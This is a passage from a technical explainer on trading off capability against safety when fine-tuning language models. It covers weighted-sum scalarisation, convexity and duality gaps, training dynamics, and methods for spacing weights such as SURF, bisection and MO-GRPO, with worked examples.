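Averaging over many prompts restores part of the convexity. With 1,000 prompts like this one, a fixed policy could answer 500 in full and refuse the other 500, for average scores of (0.5, 0.5). If the prompts differ, the weight can also determine which ones get full answers, because the trade-off between capability and safety varies across them. A policy that can treat each prompt separately still never gives the partial answer, because it maximises the weighted sum on each prompt, where either a full answer or a refusal scores higher.

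An expected score is an average over many answers, but a particular user may see only one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of measuring a policy's usefulness. If people benefit from average results over many runs, the developer should average the scores for each objective and then apply the utility function, which combines those averages into a single value. If people benefit from single outcomes, as patients do from their own treatment, the developer should apply the utility function to each outcome and then average the results.

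Suppose the utility of an answer is the smaller of its two scores. The coin flip between a full answer and a refusal has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), so the first method, which applies the utility function to the average scores, gives it 0.5. The second method, which averages the utilities of individual answers, gives it zero because every full answer and every refusal scores zero on one objective. The partial answer gets 0.4 under both methods, so it loses to the coin flip under the first and beats it under the second. With a weighted sum as the utility function, the two methods always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A developer who plots only expected scores can't see the difference between the two methods.

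The choice depends on how people use the system. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who makes the same journey every day and may want to balance the objectives on each trip or on average over a longer period. With a utility such as the smaller of the two scores, balancing the objectives within a whole trip or conversation can also require memory. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent has collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can add (4, 4) or (0, 5). After (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better because it gives a minimum of 5 instead of 4. After (3, 3), adding (4, 4) is better because it gives a minimum of 7 instead of 3. A policy that ignores its past rewards can't make the right choice in both cases.

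Randomised policies are less safe when a user can ask again. A policy that gives full instructions or refuses, each with probability 0.5, has an expected safety of 0.5 per answer, but a user who asks ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting the instructions at least once. If getting them once is enough to cause the harm, this policy is hardly safer than one that always answers in full. A policy that always gives the same partial answer reveals no more on the tenth attempt than on the first.

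Suppose an answer passes if it scores at least 0.3 on both objectives. Partial answers always pass, and the coin flip never does, although its expected scores are well above 0.3. The developer can fix this by giving a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The pass rate is then an expected value, so mixing two policies averages their pass rates.

Randomising between policies leaves a gap in the attainable set if one of the two objectives is a threshold on an average, such as a rule that certifies a model only if its expected safety is at least 0.8. A mixture of a certified and an uncertified policy is itself either certified or not, so it can't score halfway between them.

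A worst-case safety objective is the lowest safety score among all answers the policy might give. Refusals score 1 and full answers 0, so a coin flip between them scores 0, not 0.5. Always giving partial answers, which scores 0.4 on both capability and safety, is now Pareto optimal. No weight selects it, because its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of always refusing and always answering in full scores at least 0.5. The KL penalty makes a worst-case objective even less useful, because for any positive β the trained policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give. Its lowest safety score is therefore the reference model's, whatever the weight.

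A milder measure is the tail score, the average safety of the worst 10% of answers. A policy that refuses 95% of the time and otherwise answers in full has an expected safety of 0.95, but full answers make up half of its worst 10%, so its tail score is 0.5. The tail score of a mixture of policies never exceeds the average of their separate tail scores and is often lower, so mixtures of two policies may fall short of the line segment between them.

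"Worst case" sometimes means the worst objective instead of the worst answer. Grand-Clément considers a developer who maximises the smaller of two expected returns. Returns are averaged before the minimum is taken, so the attainable set stays convex and randomising can help. In the three-answer example, the coin flip raises the smaller expected score to 0.5, from 0.4 for the best fixed answer. But a policy that maximises the smaller return is sometimes only weakly Pareto optimal. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, policies with returns of (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie, although the second dominates the first.

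## What training a neural network does to the guarantee

The results so far assume that the optimiser finds an exact maximiser of the weighted sum and that the attainable set is convex. Convexity is guaranteed only if the developer can use any policy or any mixture of policies. A developer who trains a neural network can choose only among the policies that the network can represent, and keeps whichever one the optimiser reaches.

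### What remains true of a trained model

Gradient-based training changes the parameters in the direction that raises the weighted sum fastest. It slows down where the gradient of the sum, w·∇c + (1 − w)·∇s, is close to zero. A setting where this gradient is zero is Pareto stationary, which means that no small step raises both objectives to first order. The earlier proof with gradients showed that every Pareto-optimal setting is Pareto stationary when the parameters are unrestricted and the objectives are smooth. However, a poor local maximum or even a minimum can also be Pareto stationary. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tale of Two Problems* that finding even weakly Pareto-optimal solutions of non-convex problems is NP-hard in general, so algorithms often aim for Pareto stationarity instead.

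Part of the guarantee still holds if a run ends within δ of the highest possible weighted sum. No allowed model can then beat the trained one by more than δ on both objectives, because its weighted sum would be more than δ higher. But a model can beat it by more than δ on one objective. An equally capable model could be safer by up to δ/(1 − w). With δ = 0.01, that is 0.02 at w = 0.5 but 0.2 at w = 0.95, so the guarantee is weaker for the objective with the smaller weight. A developer usually can't compute δ, because that requires knowing the highest possible sum.

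### Hidden convexity

A problem has hidden convexity if it is non-convex in the variables the developer adjusts but becomes convex after a change of variables. In the strong version that Jiang and colleagues state for losses, a one-to-one map connects the original feasible set to a new one, and each loss is strongly convex in the new variables, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Each weight then has exactly one solution, and varying the weight reaches the whole front.

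Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty meets this condition, under the assumptions given earlier, when the original variables are the policy's action probabilities. In a network, the developer adjusts parameters instead. The map from parameters to policies is usually not one-to-one, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the policy. The attainable set depends only on which policies are available, so this redundancy doesn't affect it. The set changes when the network can't represent some policies.

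For example, suppose half of all requests are harmless and half are harmful. Let c be the share of harmless requests that a model answers and s the share of harmful requests that it refuses. A model that can set the two answer rates separately has a square attainable set, with (1, 1) as its best corner. Now take a tiny network with one parameter θ between 0 and 1, which answers harmless requests at rate θ and harmful ones at rate 3θ² − 2θ³. Its scores are

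c = θ and s = 1 − 3θ² + 2θ³.

Every θ is Pareto optimal within this network, because raising θ raises c and lowers s. The front bulges outward up to c = 0.5 and bends inward after that. Exact maximisation of the weighted sum reaches capabilities from 0 to 0.25, then jumps from (0.25, 0.84) to (1, 0) at w = 9/17 (about 0.53). The network acts at random and its scores are expected values, but it generally can't represent a mixture of two of its own policies, so the convexity argument doesn't apply.

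### The duality gap

How much a limited network can lose is the subject of a theorem by Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. With two objectives, their problem is to maximise expected capability c while keeping expected safety s at or above a required level b. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

c + λ·(s − b).

Maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed λ is the same as maximising the weighted sum with (1 − w)/w = λ. Let P be the highest capability that meets the requirement, and let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian. The best permitted policy has s − b ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least P, and therefore so is d(λ). The smallest d(λ) over all multipliers is the dual value D, and the duality gap is D − P.

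On the plot, P is the highest capability in the attainable set at a safety of at least b, and D is the highest capability in the convex hull of the enlarged set under the same constraint. The gap, D − P, therefore measures the depth of an inward bend along the capability axis. For the one-parameter network with b = 0.5, P is 0.5 and D is about 0.556, so the gap is about 0.056.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for unrestricted policies if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds the requirement. The proof uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures over continuous states and actions. Varying the requirement then traces the same front as varying the weights. But even with a zero gap, training at the right multiplier may return a policy that violates the requirement, because several policies may tie for the highest weighted sum, as in the monitoring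 problem.

A neural network is an ε-universal parametrisation if, for any given policy, some setting of its parameters gives action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most ε in every state, summed over actions. These small errors accumulate because a different action leads to different later states. With discount factor γ, the discounted shares of time that the given policy and its approximation spend on each state and action differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), summed over all state-action pairs.

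The bound follows from this. Multiply the returns by 1 − γ, so that they are averages per step, and let B_c and B_s be the largest possible sizes of the two rewards. The network can copy any policy while losing at most B_c·ε/(1 − γ) of capability and B_s·ε/(1 − γ) of safety. To be sure of meeting the requirement, it can copy the best policy for a requirement that is stricter by B_s·ε/(1 − γ). Making the requirement stricter costs at most λ_ε times that amount in capability, where λ_ε is the best multiplier for the stricter problem. If D_θ is the dual value for the network, then

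P ≥ D_θ ≥ P − (B_c + λ_ε·B_s)·ε/(1 − γ).

The highest capability the network itself can reach while meeting the requirement lies in the same range, so the network's duality gap can't exceed the last term. The theorem as printed applies this bound to discounted totals, but errors in totals are larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The bound shrinks to zero as ε does, but it can be loose for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ_ε = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, it allows a loss of 0.3. For an answer of T tokens with one reward at the end, similar reasoning gives an error of up to T·ε, which is 0.5 for 500 tokens and the same ε.

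Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks in the literature aren't universal, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a network can't steer hard left half the time and hard right the other half. A language model avoids this limit because it assigns a probability to every token, but its ε may still be large.

Their convergence theorem adds a separate term for optimisation error. It assumes that, for every multiplier, the learner gets within δ of the maximum value of the Lagrangian, and the final accuracy depends on δ. The theorem does not show that training a neural network achieves a small δ.

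They illustrated both errors with an agent that had to reach a goal by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each weighted problem exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced each exact solution, the gap shrank more slowly, though the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. Grouping the map's cells into coarser blocks, which limits the available policies, widened the gap. With very coarse blocks, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

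### When a shared layer is too narrow

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) works out the attainable set of a two-layer linear network. The network learns k regression tasks from the same inputs, using one shared layer of width q and a separate output head for each task. The loss is the squared error. Each prediction is linear in the inputs, but the loss is not convex in the parameters because the weights of the two layers are multiplied together.

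Let yᵢ be the vector of the best linear predictions for task i on the training data. Choosing the shared layer amounts to choosing a subspace with at most q dimensions. The best head for task i then predicts the projection of yᵢ onto that subspace. Minimising the task's loss is the same as maximising the squared length of this projection, so the squared length can serve as the task's score.

If q is at least k, the subspace can contain every yᵢ. All tasks can then reach their lowest losses together, so the front is a single point, and any positive weights select it. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a nonlinear network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. With k tasks and n training examples, a width of n·k is enough to fit every label exactly.

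A wide enough language model may still have a trade-off between capability and safety. In the theorem, each task has its own head, so the tasks compete only for space in the shared layer. In a language model, both objectives usually apply to the same answer, and one answer can't both give full instructions and refuse, however wide the model is.

If q is less than k, the tasks compete. At width one, the network can use only one direction, given by a unit vector u, and task i's score is (yᵢ·u)². As u varies, the projections yᵢ·u trace an ellipsoid. Squaring removes their signs and folds the ellipsoid into 2^(k−1) surfaces, one for each pattern of signs, counting a pattern and its reverse as the same. Where two surfaces cross at different angles, no plane can touch the attainable set from outside, because it would have to be tangent to both. No weights can therefore select such a crossing, even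 when it is Pareto optimal. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement.

The three-task example uses vectors of roughly equal length, about (0.98, 0, 0.2), (−0.49, −0.85, 0.2) and (−0.49, 0.85, 0.2). One crossing is Pareto optimal, with scores of about (0.63, 0.63, 0.04). Two other choices of u give about (0.87, 0.53, 0.04) and (0.53, 0.87, 0.04). The average of these two score vectors is (0.70, 0.70, 0.04), which is better than the crossing on the first two tasks and equal on the third, so the crossing does not maximize the weighted sum for any positive weights.

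The paper's illustration uses a different point, the perfectly balanced one where three surfaces meet, and describes it as Pareto optimal. With the printed vectors, that point scores about 0.22 on every task, while the direction (1, 0, 0) scores about (0.96, 0.24, 0.24), which is better on all three. The theorem about crossings doesn't depend on this example.

For width one, weighted sums reach the whole front if the developer can flip the signs of some of the yᵢ so that no two of them have a negative inner product. For width k − 1, they reach it if the developer can flip signs so that the inverse of the matrix of inner products has no negative entries. Hu and colleagues prove that both conditions are sufficient. They also prove that both are necessary under technical assumptions about the front, which can be dropped for three tasks. The question remains open for widths in between.

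The width-one condition becomes rare as tasks are added. It always holds for two tasks, because negating one vector changes the sign of the only inner product. If the signs of the inner products are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it holds with probability 1/2 for three tasks, 1/8 for four and 1/64 for five.

### Two tasks trace an ellipse

The two-task case is simple enough to derive directly. Let the vectors for capability and safety have lengths A and B and an angle φ between them, and let u lie in their plane at an angle t from the capability vector. The scores are

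c = A²·cos²t = (A²/2)·(1 + cos 2t),

s = B²·cos²(t − φ) = (B²/2)·(1 + cos(2t − 2φ)).

As t varies, both scores oscillate at the same frequency around fixed values, so the pair (c, s) traces an ellipse. A direction outside the plane only shortens both projections. The front is the upper right arc of the ellipse, which bulges outward, so the enlarged set is convex and each Pareto-optimal point is selected by some weight. With A = B = 1 and φ = 60°, for example, the front runs from (1, 0.25) through (0.75, 0.75) to (0.25, 1).

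If the vectors are at right angles, the ellipse becomes a straight segment between (A², 0) and (0, B²), which produces the ties described earlier. Nearly unrelated tasks give a nearly straight front, so most weights in a sweep may produce points close to its ends.

At width one, merging more tasks into two totals doesn't make trade-off points unreachable again. Let c and s each be a fixed weighted sum of several tasks' scores, and take any two directions u₁ and u₂. The unit vectors in the plane containing both directions give pairs (c, s) on an ellipse that passes through the pairs for u₁ and u₂. Every point on the segment between those pairs lies inside or on the ellipse, so some attainable pair is at least as good on both totals. The enlarged set is therefore convex. Points become unreachable only when the developer wants to control three or more scores separately, such as capability, refusal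 of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones.

Gradient ascent also works well at width one if the heads are always optimal for the current u. The weighted sum is then a quadratic function of a unit vector, and every local maximum of such a function is global.

The derivation shows only that a narrow shared layer in a linear network, with separate heads and squared errors, can't cause an inward bend in a plot of capability against safety. It doesn't rule out such a bend in a real network with two objectives, and the one-parameter network above has one with just two objectives.

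Hu and colleagues tested three tasks that fail the width-one condition, taken from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting a robot's torques. They fitted 100,000 linear networks of width one, with random weights on the losses. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and partly along its edges, and missed much of the centre. Two versions of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for steps that improve all losses at once, each found a more balanced solution in the centre.

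### Tuned weights against specialised optimisers

MGDA is one of many algorithms that adjust task weights or gradients during training. A year earlier, Xin and colleagues had asked whether such algorithms achieve anything that fixed weights can't. They trained Transformers to translate English into French and Chinese, using the large French dataset and about 26 million Chinese examples. For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They compared the weighted sum with MGDA and four other specialised optimisers, using the same batch size and number of steps, and tuned the learning rate for each on a grid from 0.05 to 5.

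Every specialised optimiser reached a point on the trade-off curve that the weighted sums had already traced. In most runs, the weights the algorithms set during training barely changed, so they behaved much like fixed weights. The pattern was similar when Chinese was replaced with German, which had only 4.5 million examples.

The specialised methods were also slower, because computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. In roughly the same time per step, Xin and colleagues could train a network four times as deep, with 187 million parameters instead of 120 million. The larger networks improved the trade-off at every weighting, which none of the specialised methods did.

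These results are evidence only about what the optimisers could reach. The true front may be better, since all of the methods could have missed the same models. The results also don't contradict the linear theory. Each translation experiment had two tasks, while the SARCOS test used the narrowest possible shared layer and three tasks chosen to fail the condition. Hu and colleagues accept the translation findings but point out that the accompanying theorem assumes convex losses, so it can't explain why weighted sums did well in Transformers. Both studies used models far smaller than current language models.

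### How gradient ascent leaves a balanced point

Earlier sections showed that an exact maximiser jumps across an inward bend. Gradient ascent reaches the same ends gradually. Take the toy scores x² and (1 − x)², with x between 0 and 1, and add a second parameter y for a flaw that lowers both:

c = x² − y² and s = (1 − x)² − y².

The front is the set of points with y = 0, and it bends inward. At w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies y by 0.98 and x's distance from 0.5 by 1.02. A run starting from x = 0.501 and y = 0.5 goes as follows.

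| Step | Capability | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.238 | 0.246 |
| 200 | 0.305 | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| 300 | 0.775 | 0.014 | 0.395 |
| 314 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

For the first hundred steps, the model improves on both objectives and approaches the front near its middle. It then moves along the front, slowly at first, and loses nearly all its safety. If it started from x = 0.499, it would end at (0, 1) instead, so two random seeds could give models at opposite ends of the front for the same weight. At other weights, the run moves away from x = 1 − w in the same way.

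MGDA would instead reduce y, leave x where it started, and stop near (0.25, 0.25), because no step along the front improves both scores. This may help explain how it reached the centre in the SARCOS test. But its final balance depends on the starting point rather than on a weight the developer sets.

**Early stopping.** A developer who stops at step 100 keeps a balanced model that the weighted sum doesn't select. Stopping early can also make the whole sweep look better behaved than it is. If every run starts from the same model and takes one small step of size η, capability changes by about

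η·[w·‖∇c‖² + (1 − w)·∇c·∇s],

where ‖∇c‖ is the length of the gradient and ∇c·∇s an inner product. This is linear in w, and so is the change in safety. Evenly spaced weights therefore give evenly spaced points on a straight line, whatever the shape of the front. A tidy curve from short fine-tuning runs is weak evidence that the front has no inward bend.

**Local optima and warm starts.** A warm start begins each run from a model that an earlier run produced, often at a neighbouring weight. This saves computation, but the result can depend on the direction of the sweep. In the one-parameter network that answers harmless requests at rate θ, gradient ascent gives these scores:

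| w | Exact maximiser | Warm starts, w rising from 0 | Warm starts, w falling from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | (0.13, 0.96) | (0.13, 0.96) | (1, 0) |
| 0.50 | (0.21, 0.88) | (0.21, 0.88) | (1, 0) |
| 0.55 | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.80) | (1, 0) |
| 0.59 | (1, 0) | (0.40, 0.65) | (1, 0) |
| 0.61 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The falling sweep stays at (1, 0) for every positive weight, because lowering θ slightly from 1 always lowers the weighted sum. The rising sweep follows a local maximum until that maximum disappears at w = 0.6. Between w = 0.53 and w = 0.6, the local maximum is not the global one, but the sweep still returns Pareto-optimal models. These models lie on the outward-bulging part of the front beside the inward bend, and exact maximisation skips them. Neither sweep returns a model between c = 0.5 and c = 1, where the front bends inward.

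Jiang and colleagues use warm starts in their method for spacing weights, and their proof treats the error caused by incomplete training separately from the error caused by using only a few weights. The proof assumes that, from any starting point, a fixed number of training steps shrinks the distance to the exact solution by a fixed factor. This assumption is reasonable under hidden strong convexity, but it fails in the one-parameter network, where a run can start near the wrong maximum and stay there. In their language-model test, they started every run from the same 10 epochs of training, then trained for 12 epochs at each weight. A shared start makes the runs easier to compare, but it can also keep all of them near the same local optimum.

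### An irregular sweep in a language model

Zhang and colleagues report a 2026 case in which weighted sums appeared to fail on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The task had two levels: the outer problem was to choose how to mix highly rated responses with poorly rated ones, and the inner problem was to train the model on the mixture. The five objectives were losses on validation sets, one for each criterion.

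They adapted two existing algorithms for two-level problems to use a weighted sum, and gave one criterion a weight of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01. Changing the favoured criterion changed the results in a way they describe as highly irregular, since the favoured criterion didn't always do best. They attribute this to the non-convexity of the problem. Their own method, which minimises the largest weighted loss, gave more regular results.

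An inward bend in the front can't explain much of this irregularity. Suppose one run favours helpfulness and another favours verbosity, and both reach their exact minima. The first run can have the higher helpfulness loss only if its other four losses are lower by a total of at least 96 times the difference. This follows from comparing the two models' weighted sums at the first run's weights, and it holds whatever the shape of the attainable set. A substantially higher helpfulness loss in the first run therefore points to incomplete optimisation or noise. Non-convexity of the training loss may still be the underlying cause, because training can stop at a local optimum.

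The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weighted sum from the effect of the algorithms that minimised it. Those algorithms come from work that assumes the inner problem is strongly convex, which isn't true of fine-tuning a language model. The rival method also differed in both its solver and how it combined the losses. The validation sets overlapped, because a response entered the set for every criterion on which it scored at least 3. The five losses may therefore have moved largely together, leaving only small differences for the weights to control. A fairer test would minimise both kinds of objective with the same solver, then apply the earlier check for failed runs.

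## Choosing and spacing the weights

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced models, even if every run maximises its weighted sum. On a smooth front that bulges outward, the selected point is where the front's slope equals −w/(1 − w), so the tangent turns from horizontal to vertical as w rises from 0 to 1. Where the front curves sharply, the tangent turns a long way over a short distance, so many weights give nearly the same model. A small change in weight moves the selected point much further along the front where it is almost straight.

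### Speed along the front

Jiang and colleagues define the traversal speed v(w) as the distance the selected point moves along the front per unit change in w. The arc length L(w) is the total distance travelled as the weight rises from 0 to w, or the integral of v. Dividing by the length of the whole front gives the normalised arc-length function

Φ(w) = L(w)/L(1),

which is the fraction of the front already covered at weight w. To get N + 1 models at equal distances along the front, the developer chooses weights with Φ(w) = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

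The speed follows from the curvature κ, the angle the tangent turns per unit of distance. The tangent's angle below the horizontal is arctan(w/(1 − w)), and differentiating this gives

v(w) = 1/(κ·(w² + (1 − w)²)).

On the quarter disc used earlier, κ is 1 everywhere, so the speed rises from 1 at the ends to 2 at w = 0.5. Weights of about 0, 0.293, 0.5, 0.707 and 1 give five evenly spaced points on its arc.

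For the KL-regularised policy with a single prompt, the speed depends on how undecided the policy is. Let V be the variance of r_c − r_s over the policy's own answers. Differentiating the formula for the best policy shows that c − s grows at the rate V/β as w rises. The front's slope then determines how this change divides between the two regularised scores. Capability rises at the rate (1 − w)·V/β and safety falls at the rate w·V/β, so

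v(w) = (V/β)·√(w² + (1 − w)²).

In the earlier example with a full answer, a refusal and a partial answer, at β = 0.2, the speed is about 0.35 at w = 0 and 2.7 at w = 0.5. At each end, the policy nearly always gives the full answer or nearly always refuses. In the middle, it often does both, and it changes about eight times as fast as at the ends. An evenly spaced sweep therefore has the fewest models in the balanced range.

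| Weights | Distances between neighbouring models |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.52, 0.33, 0.12 |
| 0, 0.32, 0.45, 0.55, 0.68, 1 | All about 0.28 |

These distances are between regularised scores. They also depend on the units. If safety were reported on a scale from 0 to 10, the arc length would mostly measure changes in safety.

### The SURF loop

A developer usually can't compute Φ in advance, because it depends on the models the sweep is meant to find. SURF estimates it during training. It starts with Φ(w) = w, which gives evenly spaced weights, and repeats four steps:

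1. Train a model at each weight for a limited number of steps, continuing from that position's previous model.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between the scores of each pair of neighbours.
3. Add up these distances, interpolate between them with a smooth increasing curve, and divide by the total to get a new estimate of Φ.
4. Blend the new estimate with the old one, giving the new one a share α, and read off the next weights.

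In the example above, the distances from the first pass add up to 1.42. The first model after w = 0 is 9% of the way along, and the next is 32%. With straight-line interpolation and α = 1, the two weights would move from 0.2 and 0.4 to about 0.30 and 0.44, close to the ideal 0.32 and 0.45. Jiang and colleagues generally use α = 0.3, which would move them only to 0.23 and 0.42. Smaller steps are safer when training is noisy, because one badly trained model distorts the distances on both sides of it.

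Their convergence proof assumes hidden strong convexity, meaning that a one-to-one change of variables makes both losses strongly convex. The losses must also be smooth, and the same constraints must limit the solution throughout the sweep. At every weight, the gradients of the two objectives must differ by at least a fixed amount along directions that the constraints allow. Under these assumptions, v stays between two positive limits and Φ has an inverse. With enough points and training per pass, the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N².

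The original three-model list violates these assumptions, because the selected point stays the same at most weights and jumps at two of them. An inward bend causes a similar jump. The distance across the jump stays large however close together the weights on either side are, so SURF's loop would keep moving weights towards the jump, where no run can find a new model.

Jumps may be common in some fields. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) studied the design of load-bearing structures. They found fronts made of pieces from different local fronts, each produced by a different group of local optima. Such a front can be disconnected or bend inward, and weighted sums left clusters of points and gaps along it.

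### Measuring coverage

The coefficient of variation of the spacing is the standard deviation of the distances between neighbouring models divided by their mean. It is zero when the models are evenly spaced. The gap ratio is the longest distance divided by the shortest, so it is at least 1. For the evenly spaced weights in the table above, the coefficient of variation is 0.52 and the gap ratio is 4.2.

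Neither measure shows whether the models are any good. Five poor models in an evenly spaced row score perfectly, and so do five good models that cover only a small part of the front. Hypervolume, the area that the models dominate, partly corrects for this. With the reference point at (0, 0), the three models (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) have a hypervolume of

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.52.

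Without the middle model, the hypervolume falls from 0.52 to 0.32. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) raises these values to 3.32 and 3.12. The middle model still adds 0.20, but this is now 6% of the total instead of 38%. A percentage gain in hypervolume therefore means little without the reference point.

### SURF on a language model

Jiang and colleagues compared SURF with evenly spaced weights in the summarisation experiment described earlier, which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for quality and faithfulness. Each method produced six models, with 12 epochs of training at each position after a shared start at w = 0.5. SURF began from the evenly spaced runs after five of those epochs and adjusted its weights during the other seven. It reused the models at w = 0 and w = 1, so it controlled only the four weights in between.

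| Measure | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Gap ratio | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |
| Hypervolume | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |

The spreads are standard deviations over ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts, all scored on the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated. If the batches are independent, the difference in the coefficient of variation is about five standard errors, while the difference in hypervolume is less than two. SURF clearly spaced these models more evenly, but the evidence that it found a better set of trade-offs is weak. The gap ratio is too noisy to add much. Leaving the KL penalty out of the scores barely changes the results, with coefficients of variation of 0.29 and 0.65 and hypervolumes of 4.24 and 4.00.

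The two kinds of measure can also disagree. On Fishwood, a small problem in which an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, SURF lowered the coefficient of variation from 0.194 to 0.026 but hardly changed the hypervolume. On a KL-regularised version of Deep Sea Treasure, averaging the parameters of the two policies at the ends of the front gave the most evenly spaced models. Their coefficient was 0.009, against 0.081 for SURF, but many of them lay below the front and their hypervolume was 20% lower. Evenly spaced weights gave less than half of SURF's hypervolume on this problem.

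### Bisection

Bisection adds one weight at a time, in a gap between two models already found. If the models differ by Δc in capability and Δs in safety, both taken as positive numbers, the next weight is

w = Δs/(Δs + Δc).

This is the weight at which the two models tie, which was used earlier to test for a coarse grid. If the new run produces a model with a higher weighted sum than theirs, the gap splits into two smaller gaps and the developer repeats the calculation in each. If it doesn't, no weight can yield a model above the segment between the two models, and the search in that gap ends.

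In the three-model example, runs at the two extreme weights find model 1 at (0.9, 0.2) and model 3 at (0.2, 0.9). These models differ by 0.7 on each objective, so the next weight is w = 0.5. That run finds model 2 at (0.7, 0.6), whose weighted sum is 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the other two. Models 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 in capability and 0.4 in safety, which gives w = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. At that weight, both have a weighted sum of about 0.667 and no model does better, so the run finds nothing new. The run for models 2 and 3, at w = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, also finds nothing new.

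Bisection therefore takes five runs, whereas the grid from 0.1 to 0.9 took nine. It also shows that the search is complete, which the grid doesn't. For a front with k supported corners, bisection needs k runs to find them and k − 1 to confirm there are no others. But a grid's runs can all go in parallel, because no weight depends on an earlier result.

On a smooth front the search never ends by itself, because every new weight yields another model. On the quarter disc, bisection first chooses 0.5 and then 0.293 and 0.707, the same weights that equal arc-length spacing gives. They match because the tangent parallel to a chord of a circle touches the arc at its midpoint. Other curves don't have this property, so bisection doesn't guarantee even spacing.

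With more than two objectives, the gaps are patches of a surface. *Adaptive weighted sum method for multiobjective optimization* (Kim and de Weck, 2006) extends their two-objective method to this case. The extended method first approximates the surface with an ordinary weighted-sum pass, then refines each patch by adding equality constraints.

### Where undiscovered models can lie

Each exact run also rules out every pair beyond the final position of its sliding line. In the three-model example, the runs at w = 1 and w = 0 show that neither capability nor safety can exceed 0.9. Before the run at w = 0.5, any undiscovered model above the segment between models 1 and 3 must lie in the triangle with corners (0.2, 0.9), (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2), which has an area of 0.245.

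The run at w = 0.5 adds the limit c + s ≤ 1.3. Any new model that a weight could select must now lie in one of two smaller triangles:

| Gap | Corners of the remaining triangle | Area | Largest possible gain at the next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | (0.7, 0.6), (0.9, 0.4), (0.9, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.067 |
| Models 2 and 3 | (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 0.9), (0.7, 0.6) | 0.03 | 0.075 |

The gain is how much higher the weighted sum would be for a model at the triangle's outer corner than for the two known models. Optimistic Linear Support, which chooses each new weight by the possible improvement on known solutions, would try w = 0.375 first. In this example, neither run improves on the known models, so both triangles shrink to line segments.

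Optimistic Linear Support scores a gap by the possible gain in weighted sum, so it can leave long, nearly straight stretches of the front unexplored. In the Deep Sea Treasure experiment, it reached 95% of SURF's hypervolume, but its gap ratio was 26.85, compared with 1.45 for SURF.

The same lines don't rule out unsupported models. After all five runs, a Pareto-optimal model at (0.75, 0.45) could still exist. It would be safer than model 1 and more capable than model 2, but training with more weights wouldn't find it because it lies below the segment between them.

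Inexact training weakens the bounds, because a run that ends δ below the highest weighted sum can miss a model that is safer by up to δ/(1 − w). With δ = 0.01 and w = 0.667, the run could miss a model that lies up to 0.03 above the segment in safety. Once the largest possible gain in every gap is below δ, further bisection mostly measures training error.

### Reward scale in group-based training

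A nominal weight can also differ from the weight that training applies. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. With two objectives, it usually adds the weighted rewards, then subtracts the group's mean from each sum and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

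The reward that varies more has more influence on the advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that, for uncorrelated rewards in a large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. *MO-GRPO* therefore divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them.

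They tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, partly by answering in English. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. With separate normalisation, both scores rose slightly and the preference rate was 69%.

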